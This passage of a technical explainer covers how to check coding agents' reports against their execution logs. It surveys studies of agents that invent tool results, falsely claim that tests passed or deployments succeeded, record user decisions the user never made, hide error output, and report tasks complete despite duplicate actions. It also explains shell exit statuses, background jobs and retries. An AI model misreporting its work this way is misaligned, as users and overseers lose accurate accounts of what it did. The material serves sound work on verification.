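An agent that overclaims a review has usually read at least some of the files. Fabricated tool use is more extreme because the agent reports a tool's action or result when no such call was executed. Bhaskar Gurram measured it in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, which first appeared in April 2026. Earlier versions relied on language-model judges, but in a later revision Gurram replaced their measurements with those of a program that compares each trace with what the tools should have done and returned.

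The tools are simulations of a calendar, a weather service, a medical office and a shop. Most of them always return the same result for the same arguments, so the program can work out the right result for a request and compare it with the agent's answer. Suppose a user asks for an appointment for a certain patient with a certain doctor on 3 March. The program makes four checks:

- Tools: did the agent execute the calls that the request requires, in any order that matters?
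- Parameters: did the executed calls have the right patient, doctor and date?
- State: did the successful changes to the system match the requested ones exactly, with none missing and none extra? This check applies only to requests that change something.
- Answer: does the agent's answer contain the values it should, and does every value in it come from the correct tool results or from the request itself?

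Together, the checks test more than honesty. An agent that looks up the wrong city fails even if it accurately reports what it did and found. The important question for fabrication is whether any call ran.

People who read only the answers were poor at noticing when the agent had run no tool. Three annotators judged 100 answers against short task descriptions, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai". The program could also score 85 of these answers, and it disagreed with the annotators' majority on 18. In eight of the 18, the agent had run no tool but described a plausible result, which the annotators accepted. Gurram compared all 18 with the recomputed tool results, which supported the program in 16 cases and the annotators in none. The other two were ambiguous.

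Gurram then counted fabrications for 13 models. A trace counted if the model had received no tool output but its answer still asserted an action or result that only a tool could have provided. The traces came from an experiment in which Gurram altered an argument of the first tool call, but in these cases there was no call to alter. Rates ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 38.5% for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. The true rates may be higher, because the rule did not count about a third of the cases that a language-model judge flagged. No human has yet labelled these traces to check whether the rule or the judge is right.

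Much of the problem came from the harness. The model was supposed to write either a tool request or a final answer, each on a labelled line, and to wait for the result after a request. But the harness had no stop sequence, a string at which the model's output is cut off, so a model could write a request and then a final answer containing the result it predicted. When the output contained both, the harness discarded the request, passed the final answer with its invented result to the user, and ended the session. Of the 469 proprietary-model traces without a tool call, 462 followed this pattern.

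The interface can change a model's behaviour. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of traces in this harness and in 93.5% with its built-in tool-call format. Simulating the tools seems to matter less. In a small pilot with four OpenAI models, fabrication rates were 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

The rates come from a single harness and from old models, some of which, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, are several generations behind those in OverclaimBench, so they don't show how often agents fabricate tool use today. The mechanism still matters to anyone building a checker. The model did write a request, so a log assembled from the model's text would contain something that looks like a tool call. Only a record of what the harness executed shows that the call never ran.

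### False reports in real coding sessions

Benchmarks can't measure how often false reports trouble people in ordinary work. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such reports in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. Some developers used an agent in a code editor, and others used one from the command line.

The researchers defined an episode of misalignment as a breakdown that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or objects to what it did. A language model read each session as a whole and listed such episodes with quotations. A second pass discarded nearly half of them because the quotations did not support them, leaving 16,118. Two human annotators examined 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine.

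Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.58% of the episodes, or about 3,600. The share was 20.36% in editor sessions and 26.66% in command-line sessions. Typically, the agent said that a feature worked, or that an upload, test run or deployment had succeeded, and the developer's next message showed otherwise.

The 22.58% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure what proportion of reports are false. A false report that the developer believed or quietly worked around never became an episode. Tang and colleagues also didn't check the agents' claims against tool calls one by one. Many of the claims were about effects, such as whether a button works, which the log may not settle but a developer can see at once. The errors people notice therefore differ in part from those a log check reveals. A developer who tries the feature will notice that it is broken, but is unlikely to notice that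 the agent skipped 59 files.

From February 2025 to April 2026, misalignment episodes became rarer per developer message, but inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of those episodes. This increase in share is statistically significant when all sessions are combined. The share also rose within editor sessions and within command-line sessions, but neither increase is significant on its own, so some of the overall increase may come from the growing number of command-line sessions in the data.

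Transluce returned to the subject in August 2026 with *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which did compare claims with transcripts. The study used a language model to check 8,600 coding sessions for "overselling", which includes false claims of completion and claims made with more certainty than the evidence justifies. If an agent said that the tests passed, the model searched the transcript for a test run and counted the claim as unsupported if there was none. A second model generated arguments against every case that the first had labeled severe.

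Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of sessions. "Severe" means flagrant or with serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live, so the figure excludes lesser false claims. In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a software design and record the answers. The question tool was broken, and all sixteen calls came back empty. The agent nevertheless wrote down a specific decision after each call, saved the decisions in a file for other agents to follow, and gave the user a summary of choices the user had never made. A checker would have to look at the empty results to catch this, because the log does contain sixteen matching calls.

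The 1.8% rate of severe cases is compatible with the 35.9% of OverclaimBench runs that contained an explicit false claim. The 1.8% covers only the worst cases across all sorts of sessions, while the 35.9% includes runs with any explicit false claim in long reviews designed to be difficult. The two field studies are also not fully independent, because both use the public sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected.

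### Actions missing from the report

Checkers can also start from the log and look for events the report leaves out. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured such omissions in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, a study from Tencent. They turned facts from the records of 37 coding tasks, such as a failed attempt or a remaining risk, into 4,799 questions. The same model scored 52.0% when it answered them from the agent's reports alone and 92.7% when it answered from the full record of the agent's work.

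The gap was still 34.8 points at the end of the 30 tasks in which hidden tests confirmed the fix, so failed work does not fully explain it. In one session on Django, a framework for building websites, the agent noticed that a password change could, with some custom user models, cause a server error when the user next visited from another device, but its progress reports did not convey this.

More often, the report mentioned the matter but gave too little detail. Two annotators attributed an estimated 55% and 59% of the missing information to this lack of detail, and 42% and 34% to facts the report omitted entirely. The agents usually still had the information, and they answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when the researchers asked them directly.

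Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted actions instead, and found that reports referred to an average of 9.4% of the actions in their sessions. This figure is low in large part because the program matched each claim to at most one action, so a sentence such as "I updated all twelve files" would count as covering one edit. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Even if all four claims were matched, they would cover only about 7% of the actions.

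Part of the matching also relied on the language-model judge that had failed Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's own validation check. They argue that if the judge was too generous to the agents, it could only have made the reports look more complete than they were. The same judge found 35.3% of the claims unsupported, but they draw no conclusion from that number, and it should not be used as a rate of false reports.

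They also found that the more an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log. This suggests that false claims could arise when an agent reports a step it planned but never took. However, some of this pattern is built into the measure, because if every planned step appears in the log in the planned order, the report cannot match the plan better than it matches the log.

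Unlike a false claim, an omission gives a checker no sentence to test. Every useful report leaves out most of the log, so a checker needs a standard for what the report should have included before calling an omission a fault. OverclaimBench has one, because its prompts ask the agent to say how it scoped the review, and a reader who gets no warning of a gap will reasonably assume there is none. Most sessions have no such instruction. Transluce's researchers found omissions harder to detect than false statements, partly because the judge had to check the entire transcript.

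Leaving an event out of a report matters most when knowing about it would change how the user reads one of the report's claims. In the web-service example, omitting a routine file read would have done no harm, but the unreported timeout is the reason to doubt the word "once". A checker can look for such omissions by going through the failed and timed-out entries in the log and identifying which claims in the report depend on each one.

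## Compound shell commands: one log entry, several actions

Reviewing the failed entries helps only if the log marks them as failed. It may not do so for entry 2 in the web-service example, `cd app && pytest -q | tail -n 3; echo done`. The line contains four commands, but the entry has only one exit status, that of `echo done`, which almost never fails.

Agents often write lines like this. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) had two models do simulated office work with different sets of tools. When the only tool was Bash, a widely used shell, 94.3% of the shell calls on one benchmark were compound, under a broad definition that included redirected output and multi-line scripts. The median call contained four commands. Just over half of the calls used pipes, and just over half used `&&` or `||`. On a second benchmark, which tested long-document analysis, 96.5% of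 calls were compound, but the median was only 1.5 commands because the agents mostly ran longer embedded programs.

Other counts of commands per turn are lower. In the successful terminal sessions that *FACET* (2026) analyses, agents issued 39,136 commands in 15,075 turns, about 2.6 per turn. In *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026), one agent exploring code repositories averaged 14.1 commands in 10.4 steps. These counts all come from research tasks, so the rate in ordinary coding sessions may well differ.

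### What an exit status of zero establishes

The Bash manual explains how a line gets its exit status, mainly in GNU's *3.2.3 Pipelines* and GNU's *3.2.4 Lists of Commands*. Let `a` and `b` be any two commands:

- `a | b` runs both at once, feeds the output of `a` to `b`, and returns the status of `b`. A zero shows nothing about whether `a` succeeded.
- `a && b` runs `b` only if `a` returned zero. A zero for the line shows that both succeeded. Any other number shows that one of them failed, but not which.
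- `a || b` runs `b` only if `a` failed. A zero shows that at least one of them succeeded.
- `a || true` returns zero whatever `a` did, because `true` does nothing and always succeeds.
- `a; b` runs `b` in any case and returns its status.
- `(a; b)` does the same in a subshell, a separate copy of the shell. As Oregon State University's *Grouping Constructs* explains, variables set inside the parentheses do not affect the outer shell.

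(A line that ends in a single `&` also returns zero, before its command has finished.)

Pipes bind most tightly, then `&&` and `||`, then `;`. Bash therefore enters the folder `app` and, if that works, runs the tests and pipes their output into `tail`. It then runs `echo done` whether or not the earlier commands succeeded.

If the agent had run only `cd app && pytest -q`, an exit status of zero would have supported the claim that the tests passed. Adding `| tail -n 3` shortened the output and replaced pytest's exit status with that of `tail`, which `; echo done` then replaced with that of `echo`.

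### Entry 2 in four cases

Suppose the project has 40 tests. The program pytest returns 1 if any test fails and 5 if it finds no tests.

| Case | `cd app` | `pytest -q` | `tail -n 3` | `echo done` | Logged status | Output, apart from "done" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The folder `app` is missing | 1 | did not run | did not run | 0 | 0 | "No such file or directory", on stderr |
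| Two tests fail | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ends with "2 failed, 38 passed" |
| pytest finds no tests | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | "no tests ran" |
| All tests pass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ends with "40 passed" |

The logged status is the same in all four cases, but a checker can tell them apart from the output. The line "2 failed, 38 passed" supports the claim that the agent ran the tests and contradicts the claim that they passed. "No tests ran" contradicts "ran the tests" as a user would understand it, even though pytest started and finished.

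The missing folder is harder to spot because its error message goes to stderr. If the log kept only stdout, the whole output is the word "done", as it would be if the folder existed but pytest was not installed. In both cases, the missing test summary is evidence that the tests did not run normally, because `pytest -q` ends a normal run with a summary line and `tail` would have kept it. This reasoning would fail for `head -n 3`, which keeps only the first three lines and would usually cut off the summary.

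`; echo done` prints "done" whether or not the earlier commands succeeded, so the word is not evidence that they did. With `&& echo done` instead, it would at least show that the folder existed and that `tail` succeeded. An agent trying to be careful can make a similar mistake by ending the line with `echo "exit: $?"`, which prints the most recent exit status. After a pipe into `tail`, that is the status of `tail`, so the output of a failed test run would include "exit: 0".

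### What `pipefail` and `set -e` change

According to GNU's *4.3.1 The Set Builtin*, Bash's `pipefail` option makes a pipeline return the status of the last command that failed, or zero if none did. The option is off by default. In *Add set -o pipefail*, Weeks asked for it to be added to POSIX, the common standard for Unix-like systems, arguing that in most script pipelines, every command is expected to succeed. The standard's maintainers accepted the request.

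On its own, `pipefail` does nothing for entry 2. When tests fail, the pipeline now returns 1, but `echo done` still runs afterwards and the log still shows zero. A second option, `set -e`, tells the shell to exit when a command fails, with several exceptions. The manual's rules give these logged statuses:

| Change to entry 2 | Folder missing | Tests fail | No tests found | Tests pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
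| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `pipefail` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `set -e` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `set -e` and `pipefail` | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| `echo done` removed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `echo done` removed, `pipefail` | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

`set -e` and `pipefail` are often recommended together for careful scripts, but with both set, the log still shows a success when the folder is missing. This happens because `set -e` ignores a failure in a chain of `&&` unless the failing command is the last one. When `cd app` fails, the shell skips the tests and runs `echo done`. Only the last row separates success from all three failures, and even there the missing folder and the failed tests have the same status.

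Experienced programmers also miss these exceptions. Jane Street's *when bash scripts bite* describes a script at the trading firm that built a list of valid email users and sent it to the mail servers. The script used both options, but one day the query for the users failed inside an `echo` command. The `echo` still succeeded, so the script deployed an empty list. The Wooledge wiki, a long-standing guide to Bash, calls the rules for `set -e` "extremely convoluted" and warns that they change between versions.

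A harness that turned on `pipefail` for every call would get some false alarms. The search tool `grep` returns 1 when it finds no match, which may be the result the agent wanted, and a command can fail because `head` stopped reading its output early. Some shells also reject the option. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, ran benchmark solutions written for Bash in dash, the shell behind `/bin/sh` on some Linux systems, and five stopped at `set -o pipefail`. Fan and colleagues' harness passes its commands to `/bin/sh`, so whether an agent can use `pipefail` in it depends on the machine.

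### A test command that ran no tests

Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, found this kind of hidden failure in agents' actual work. They were studying instruction files such as `AGENTS.md`, which tell coding agents how to work on a project and can fall out of date. They took three outdated lines from real projects: a test command, the location of some code, and a procedure for adding a component. Agents then fixed 22 bugs, most of them planted, with the line left as it was, corrected, or removed. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each did every task five to seven times under each condition, for a total of 732 runs in Claude Code.

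The outdated test command was `pytest tests/ifds`. The tests had moved to another folder, so pytest ran nothing and exited with an error. But every run that used the command piped its output through `tail` or `head`, so the shell reported success. This happened in 64 of the 80 runs with the outdated line, and Claude Code marked none of the empty test runs as errors.

In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated line, and in none of its 40 runs with the corrected line, the first check of the fix was a test command that ran no tests. In all 40 runs with the outdated line, the first such command printed that the folder was missing and that no tests had run. But in 16 of the 38 runs in which Haiku used the old path, it added `2>/dev/null`, which discards stderr, so the error message never reached the log.

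In all 40 Sonnet runs and 36 of the 38 Haiku runs, the agent noticed the problem and later ran tests from the right place, usually within a few calls. A closing statement that the tests passed could therefore be true and supported by a later entry. But a matcher that takes the first entry containing `pytest`, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's rules would, could pick the empty run instead. The finished code would not reveal the empty run either, because agents fixed the bug in 79 of 80 runs whether the test command was outdated or correct.

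The figure of 19 in 40 comes from one command in one project, with eight bugs and two models from the same company, so it doesn't show how often test runs are empty in general. The failure was also easier to notice when agents went to the missing folder named in the outdated procedure. Claude Code then flagged an error in 20 of 24 Haiku runs and 13 of 31 Sonnet runs.

Mehtiyev and colleagues propose four safeguards, none of which they tested:

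- The harness could flag paths in an instruction file that do not exist.
- The shell could set `pipefail`.
- The agent could treat "no tests ran" as a failure.
- An agent that works around a missing path could say so in its final summary and propose a correction.

They say that `pipefail` does not help when the agent hides the error. This is right for `|| true`, which replaces the failing exit status with success, but it seems too pessimistic for `2>/dev/null`, which discards the error message and leaves the status alone, so a checker would still see that something had failed. Treating "no tests ran" as a failure looks like the most useful of the four for checking reports, since a program can search existing logs for that phrase.

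### The same text can be a different action

The logged text of a command line may not determine what the agent did, even if every command in it runs and succeeds. To decide whether two actions are the same, Yang and colleagues compare the program, its arguments in order, the operators, the working directory, the relevant environment variables and the input. The operators appear in the text, but the rest can depend on things outside it because the shell resolves them only when it runs the line.

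The command `rm -r "$OUT"/*` deletes everything in the folder whose name is stored in the variable `OUT`. The value may come from a settings file or from the environment the harness started in, and the log contains neither. If `OUT` is empty, the command becomes `rm -r /*` and tries to delete the whole file system, but the log entry is the same.

A wildcard can also make one command run many files. The line `pytest tests/test_*.py` runs whichever files match at that moment, so an agent that reports running "all the tests" may have run 12 files or 200. An alias, a shell function or the search path can also determine which program `pytest` starts.

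Some harnesses keep one shell open between calls, so the working directory affects entry 2 itself. In such a harness, a successful first run leaves the shell inside `app`. A second identical call then looks for another `app` inside it, fails at `cd`, and again logs a zero. A checker has to follow every earlier change of directory to know which folder a relative path refers to, and this is easy to get wrong. The program Mehtiyev and colleagues wrote to detect use of the outdated paths at first missed relative paths after a change of directory, and correcting it changed the results for 19 Sonnet runs.

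Commands that run scripts leave the most detail out of the log. An entry such as `./deploy.sh` or `make test` refers to instructions in a file, which the agent or the user may have edited since it last ran. A checker can reconstruct the version that ran if the agent made every edit with a file tool that records its changes, but usually can't if someone edited the file another way. Agents also write scripts for their own use. When Mak and colleagues encouraged agents to save reusable tools, the median shell call on the document benchmark shrank from 12 lines to 5, because the details of the action had moved into files. Agents used one such script, `extract_text.py`, in 254 combinations of task and model.

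Sometimes the shell receives different text from what is in the log. Yang and colleagues replayed recorded calls from developers' sessions on Windows through the wrapper that Claude Code puts around a Bash command. They replaced the final step with a program that reported the text it received and executed nothing. Of the 7,491 calls that contained blocks of inline text, double backslashes or at least 1,000 characters, 12.0% arrived as a different action. No other Bash call changed, so about 2.8% of all 32,259 Bash calls were affected. Of the 663 calls that had run with altered backslashes, 535 ran the wrong action without reporting an error.

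Whether the shell receives a command as logged depends heavily on the system. On Linux, when the harness passed the command to its shell as an argument, every call arrived as written, including 161,214 from a single group of test sessions. For most Linux logs, a checker can therefore trust that the shell received the logged line, but this doesn't establish what the line expanded to.

### Getting more from the log

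#### Parsing the line

A checker can parse a command line into a syntax tree, which shows the commands in the line and how the operators join them. Some harnesses already do this for other reasons. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that one of them, OpenCode, parses every shell command before deciding whether to ask for permission. For commands that handle files, OpenCode also works out which paths the arguments refer to.

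For entry 2, the tree would show that the logged status belongs to `echo` and that `pytest` runs only if `cd` succeeds, which is enough to stop a checker from treating the zero as a test result. Parsers have little difficulty with ordinary commands. The comparisons in Yang and colleagues' study, which rely on the shell's own parsing, gave a verdict on 99.98% of the Bash calls. But a tree shows what a line could do, not which branch the shell took. A parser also can't fully recover commands that the shell generates while it is running, a limit that *FACET* acknowledges for its own counts.

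#### One command per call

If the agent made a separate call for each command, each command would have its own log entry and status. OpenAI's shell format allows a compromise in which one call contains several commands but has a separate outcome for each.

If each command had its own call, a line with four commands, the median for Bash-only agents on Mak and colleagues' first benchmark, would become four calls, and the model would have to read each result. In the same study, agents with only specialised tools, which perform one action per call, used a median of 19,600 tokens of tool-call text per task, against 9,000 for agents with only Bash. The difference is suggestive at best because the tools differed in other ways too. Separate calls also lose the folder and variables set by earlier calls unless the harness preserves them. A single command such as `make test` can still perform several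 actions within one call.

A harness can remove one reason for compound commands. Agents pipe into `tail` to keep long output out of their context. If the harness shortens the output itself and always keeps the end, the agent can run plain `pytest -q`, and the log will contain both the test summary and the correct exit status.

#### Recording each part's status

Bash stores the exit statuses of the commands in the most recent pipeline in a list called `PIPESTATUS`. A copy saved by the harness or the agent just before `echo done` would contain a single 1 if the folder was missing, "1 0" if tests failed, "5 0" if there were no tests, and "0 0" if the tests passed. These values would distinguish all four cases without any of the output.

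The harness has to read `PIPESTATUS` before `echo done` runs, because `echo done` counts as a pipeline of one command and would leave a single zero there every time. To read it that early, the harness has to insert code into the agent's command, and rewriting commands is risky. In a test by Yang and colleagues, SWE-ReX, a tool that splits commands and rejoins them with `;`, silently changed 12 of them. Other shells also do not normally treat `PIPESTATUS` specially, according to GNU's *5.2 Bash Variables*.

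#### Logging resolved arguments

With `set -x`, Bash prints each simple command to stderr after filling in variables and wildcards but before running it. The entry for `rm -r "$OUT"/*` would then list the actual files, and the entry for `pytest tests/test_*.py` the actual tests. In entry 2, the trace would also show which commands the shell reached. If the folder was missing, the trace would contain `cd app` and `echo done` but neither `pytest` nor `tail`.

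Of the four remedies, this one handles variables and wildcards best, but it has drawbacks. The shell prints each command before running it, so the trace contains no exit statuses and works best together with `PIPESTATUS`. The trace also doesn't cover what happens inside the programs the shell starts. For `python deploy.py`, it shows the script's name but nothing the script does. Finally, a command that the agent wrote with `$API_KEY` would appear in the log with the key itself, so anyone who keeps such traces needs to remove credentials from them or restrict who can read them.

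## Background processes, timeouts and retries

Entry 3 of the web-service example, `./serve --port 8080 &`, contains only one command, so splitting or tracing the command line does not help. The `&` makes the shell start the command in the background and carry on. The shell has no exit status from the server yet, so it returns zero, as GNU specifies. It would also return zero if the server crashed a second later or if `./serve` did not exist.

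The entry supports "I started the server" in the sense that the agent launched it, but not "the server is running", which depends on what happened next. The agent said "restarted", which also implies that an old server stopped, and the log shows no command to stop one. The claim could still be true, because the old server may have crashed earlier or `./serve` may replace it automatically. But if the old server is still running, it probably still holds port 8080, so the new one would normally fail to start and users would keep getting the old code.

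### Evidence that a server is running

Later entries can settle the question, depending on what they checked.

One check is whether the process still exists. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a test of how well language models can break ciphers, tells agents to send a command's output to a file and save its process ID, the number that identifies it to the operating system. Later the agent runs a command that uses `kill -0` with that number, which only tests whether the process exists, and prints RUNNING or DONE. RUNNING supports a claim that the process was alive at that moment. DONE doesn't show that the process succeeded, because the command prints it whenever the test fails, including after a crash. The logged status is zero in both cases because the command ends with a successful `echo`.

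A request to port 8080 is closer to what users care about, but if the old server is still running, the reply may come from it. A reply that only the new code could give, such as a new version number, would be good evidence for the claim that the server was restarted.

The last check is the job's final exit status, which a checker needs for a build or a test run. For a server, an exit status counts against a claim that it is running, because it means the server has stopped. The shell's `wait` command returns the real status of a background job, according to GNU's *7.2 Job Control Builtins*, but only in the shell that started the job. In any other shell it returns 127. Claude Code runs each Bash command in a separate process, so a `wait` in a later call would return 127 even if the job had succeeded.

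### How harnesses run long commands

The simplest way to handle a long command is to kill it at a fixed time limit. OpenDev, an open-source agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026), did this at first and killed every development server it launched. It now compares each command with 16 patterns typical of server programs and moves any match to the background. A log entry can therefore record a background launch even though the command has no `&`.

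| Harness | When a command goes to the background | What identifies it | Time limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenDev | When it matches a server pattern | Task ID | 60 seconds without output; 600 seconds in total |
| Claude Code | On request, or when it reaches its foreground limit | Task ID and output file | In the foreground, 2 minutes by default; in the background, usually 30 minutes if the session is unattended |
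| OpenClaw | On request, or after 10 seconds | Session ID | 30 minutes by default |
| Gemini CLI | On request, or with `&` | Process ID | A configurable period without output |

The details for Gemini CLI come from Google's *Shell tool (`run_shell_command`)*, and those for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, come from its *Background exec and process tool*.

Whether a command keeps running after a timeout depends on the harness. In Fan and colleagues' harness, `timed_out` means the process is dead. In Claude Code, a foreground command that reaches its time limit normally keeps running in the background, and the result includes the task ID and the path of the output file. A checker that treats every timeout as the end of the command would miss anything a Claude Code command did after timing out.

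Some tools, such as OpenDev and Gemini CLI, stop a command that has printed nothing for a set time. This timeout lets a build that prints steadily keep running, but it can kill a healthy test suite that prints nothing for a minute. The log then holds partial output, perhaps 30 passing tests and no summary line. This supports a claim that those 30 tests passed but leaves a claim about the whole suite undetermined.

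The log entry for the call that starts a background command often lacks the command's output. The shell tool in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) comes with advice to redirect a long command's output to a file and inspect the file afterwards. The output then appears in the log only if the agent makes a later call to read the file. OpenClaw keeps background output in memory and adds it to the chat history only when the agent requests it. If an agent starts tests in the background and never checks their output, the log contains no test results.

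Some background processes keep running after the agent's final report, while others stop before it. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, a background command started by the main conversation keeps running after the final response until it exits, someone stops it or it reaches a time limit. One started by a foreground subagent stops when that subagent's run ends. A subagent could start a server, check the port and truthfully report that the server is running, but the server would stop when the subagent finished. If the main agent then repeated the report to the user, a checker would be wrong to mark "is running" as supported because the log contains a successful port request.

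### Joining a launch to its outcome

A claim such as "I ran the full test suite" treats a background job as one action, but the log may have a launch, several polls (calls that ask how the job is getting on) and a completion. To join them, a checker can:

1. take the task, session or process ID from the result of the launch
2. find every later entry that contains this ID or the path of the output file
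3. sort these entries by time and combine their output
4. take the exit status from the entry that records the end of the job, or treat the outcome as unknown if there is none

Suppose an agent runs the tests in the background:

| Time | Call | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:00 | Launch `pytest -q` | Running, session `k7` |
| 10:05 | Poll `k7` | Running, 20 tests passed so far |
| 10:12 | Poll `k7` | Exit status 1, "2 failed, 38 passed" |

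If the agent reported at 10:06 that all the tests had passed, the claim was undetermined at the time, and the entry at 10:12 contradicts it. A checker that looked only at the launch, or stopped reading at the report, would miss the failure. A checker should also count this as one test run, not three.

A poll in OpenClaw returns only the output since the last poll, so a checker has to join the pieces together. OpenDev's equivalent returns the last 100 lines each time, so consecutive results can overlap, and joining them without removing the overlap would count some tests twice. Claude Code also has a Monitor tool that feeds each line of a background command's output back to the model as it appears, according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*. A checker that searches only for polls would miss those lines.

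In Docker's *Background Jobs Tool*, the calls that view, stop and wait for a job all use the ID from the launch. If the job finishes within the wait limit, 60 seconds by default, the wait call returns its exit code. Otherwise, the call returns the output so far and the job continues. A wait entry in the log is therefore evidence that the job finished only if it contains an exit code.

A background job may have succeeded even if the log doesn't record its completion. By default, OpenClaw notifies the agent when a background command fails or finishes with output, but not when it succeeds without output. A restart also erases OpenClaw's background sessions, so the agent can't recover the result by polling later.

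Only the port number could link the launch in entry 3 to a later check. The command doesn't save the process ID, and the example log has no output that might contain it.

### What a timeout leaves open

Killing a local process at least stops it. When a call to a remote service times out, the harness stops waiting but the service may carry on. That is the situation in entry 5, where the first attempt to email customer B timed out. Three things could have happened:

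| Before the timeout | Emails to B after entry 6 succeeds |
| --- | --- |
| The request never reached the mail service | 1 |
| The service had the request but had not finished with it | 2, if it went on to send the email |
| The service sent the email, but its reply was lost | 2 |

Entry 6 shows that the service accepted an email, so at least one should have gone out. "Once" is true if the first request never arrived and false if the service completed it, before or after the timeout. The two entries don't show which happened.

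Finding no copy in the sent-mail folder between the two attempts would not establish what happened to the first email. It might not have gone out yet, or the folder might lag behind. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) counts a retry as justified if there is proof that the first attempt ended without an effect and can have none later, or if the service guarantees that repeating the request cannot produce a second effect. An ordinary "not found" result provides neither.

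Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking alone can't guarantee that a task is completed without duplicates. If an agent always completes the task within a time *T* when its first request is lost, it must resend the request within *T*. Now suppose the first request is slow instead of lost, and takes effect after more than *T* + λ, where λ is the delay before an effect becomes visible. The agent observes the same things in both cases until it retries, so it retries here too and produces a duplicate. If the service has no other protection, the agent can avoid this only when there is a known limit Δ on how long a request can remain unfinished. It can then wait for Δ + λ before checking whether the request took effect.

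A checker can use the same limit. If the mail service finishes or drops every request within 90 seconds, and its sent folder lags by at most two minutes, an empty folder three and a half minutes after entry 5 would show that the first email never went out. Without a known limit, an empty folder can't prove that the email wasn't sent, although it becomes stronger evidence as the hours pass.

### How many duplicates blind retrying produces

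Suppose a client repeats a request until it gets a reply, without checking anything in between. Each request is lost on the way with probability *a*. If a request arrives, the service carries it out, but the reply is late or lost with probability *b*.

Lost requests lead to more attempts but not to more executions, so the duplicates depend only on the replies. The first execution always happens eventually. A second happens if the first reply is lost, with probability *b*, a third if the second reply is lost as well, with probability *b*², and so on. The expected number of executions per intended action is

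**1 + *b* + *b*² + … = 1/(1 − *b*)**

With *b* = 0.01 this is about 1.0101, or roughly 10 extra executions per 1,000 intended actions. The result does not depend on *a*. An unreliable outgoing connection raises the average number of attempts, 1/((1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)), which slows the client but does not cause duplicates.

A reply that arrives after the client has timed out counts as lost, so a shorter time limit raises *b*. If 5% of requests take longer than the limit, the formula gives about 53 extra executions per 1,000 actions. The formula assumes that losses are independent, but in an outage they come in clusters, and one action may be repeated many times.

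The same two probabilities give the chance that a particular timeout hides a completed action:

**(1 − *a*)*b* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*b*)**

If requests and replies are each lost 1% of the time, this is almost exactly one half, so customer B is about as likely to have received two emails as one. If only one request in 1,000 is lost and *b* stays at 1%, the chance of two emails rises to about 91%.

### What agents do after a timeout

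Good agents don't retry a request without first checking whether it took effect. Li measured how agents behave in Limbo, a set of six simulated services for tasks such as billing customers, sending email and deploying software. In each run, Limbo interfered with a chosen request and counted every effect in a ledger that the agent could not see. A duplicate charge still counted even if the agent later refunded it. The study covers 25,930 runs with nine models, some in commercial harnesses.

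| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Duplicates: six frontier models | Duplicates: two weaker models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carried out, reply lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| Carried out, but the service returned an error | Server error | 8% | 47% |
| Carried out 90 seconds later | Timeout | 56% | About 70% |
| Delivered twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

The ninth model, GPT-4.1, is missing because it completed only part of the test.

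After a timeout, the frontier models usually checked whether the request had taken effect before they tried again. This check nearly always worked if the service had already acted, but often failed if the service was just about to act. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating a slow request produced a duplicate. Most had waited as long as the documentation said an effect could take to appear, but they counted from the timeout, before the service had acted.

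Making the harness wait before checking and repeating a slow request worked best when the delay was predictable. When every slow request took 90 seconds and the harness waited 120 seconds, each effect happened exactly once in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, the share of such runs rose from 34% with no enforced wait to 67% with a five-minute wait and 84% with a one-hour wait.

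Agents rarely mentioned the problem. Of 1,279 runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed in 90%, and in 80% it also listed nothing in the reporting tool's field for uncertainties. A log check would catch many of these cases, since a timeout followed by an identical successful call is easy to find.

These percentages cover only requests that went wrong, so they can't be compared directly with the 10 in 1,000 above. If 1% of replies are lost and a frontier model duplicates 0.5% of those actions, there is one duplicate in 20,000 actions. If 1% of requests are slow instead, the rate is about 5.6 in 1,000. Limbo doesn't establish how often either fault occurs in real services. Every task ended with an instruction to do each action exactly once. When Li removed that instruction for six models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on the faults that an immediate check can resolve.

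*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested an agent that was told to retry without checking. It produced duplicates in 20% to 76% of runs, depending on the task and the number of faults. A wrapper that checked before each retry and attached a key to each request reduced this to between 0% and 20%. The comparison exaggerates how much the wrapper would help a good agent, because the baseline agent was told not to check. The experiments used one small model on two simulated tasks, with 25 runs per setting.

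In the setting with the most faults, the wrapped agent succeeded in every run of a task that included a welcome message, but 20% of those runs had a duplicate effect. A checker therefore can't infer from a correct final state that each action happened only once.

### Retries that the log does not show

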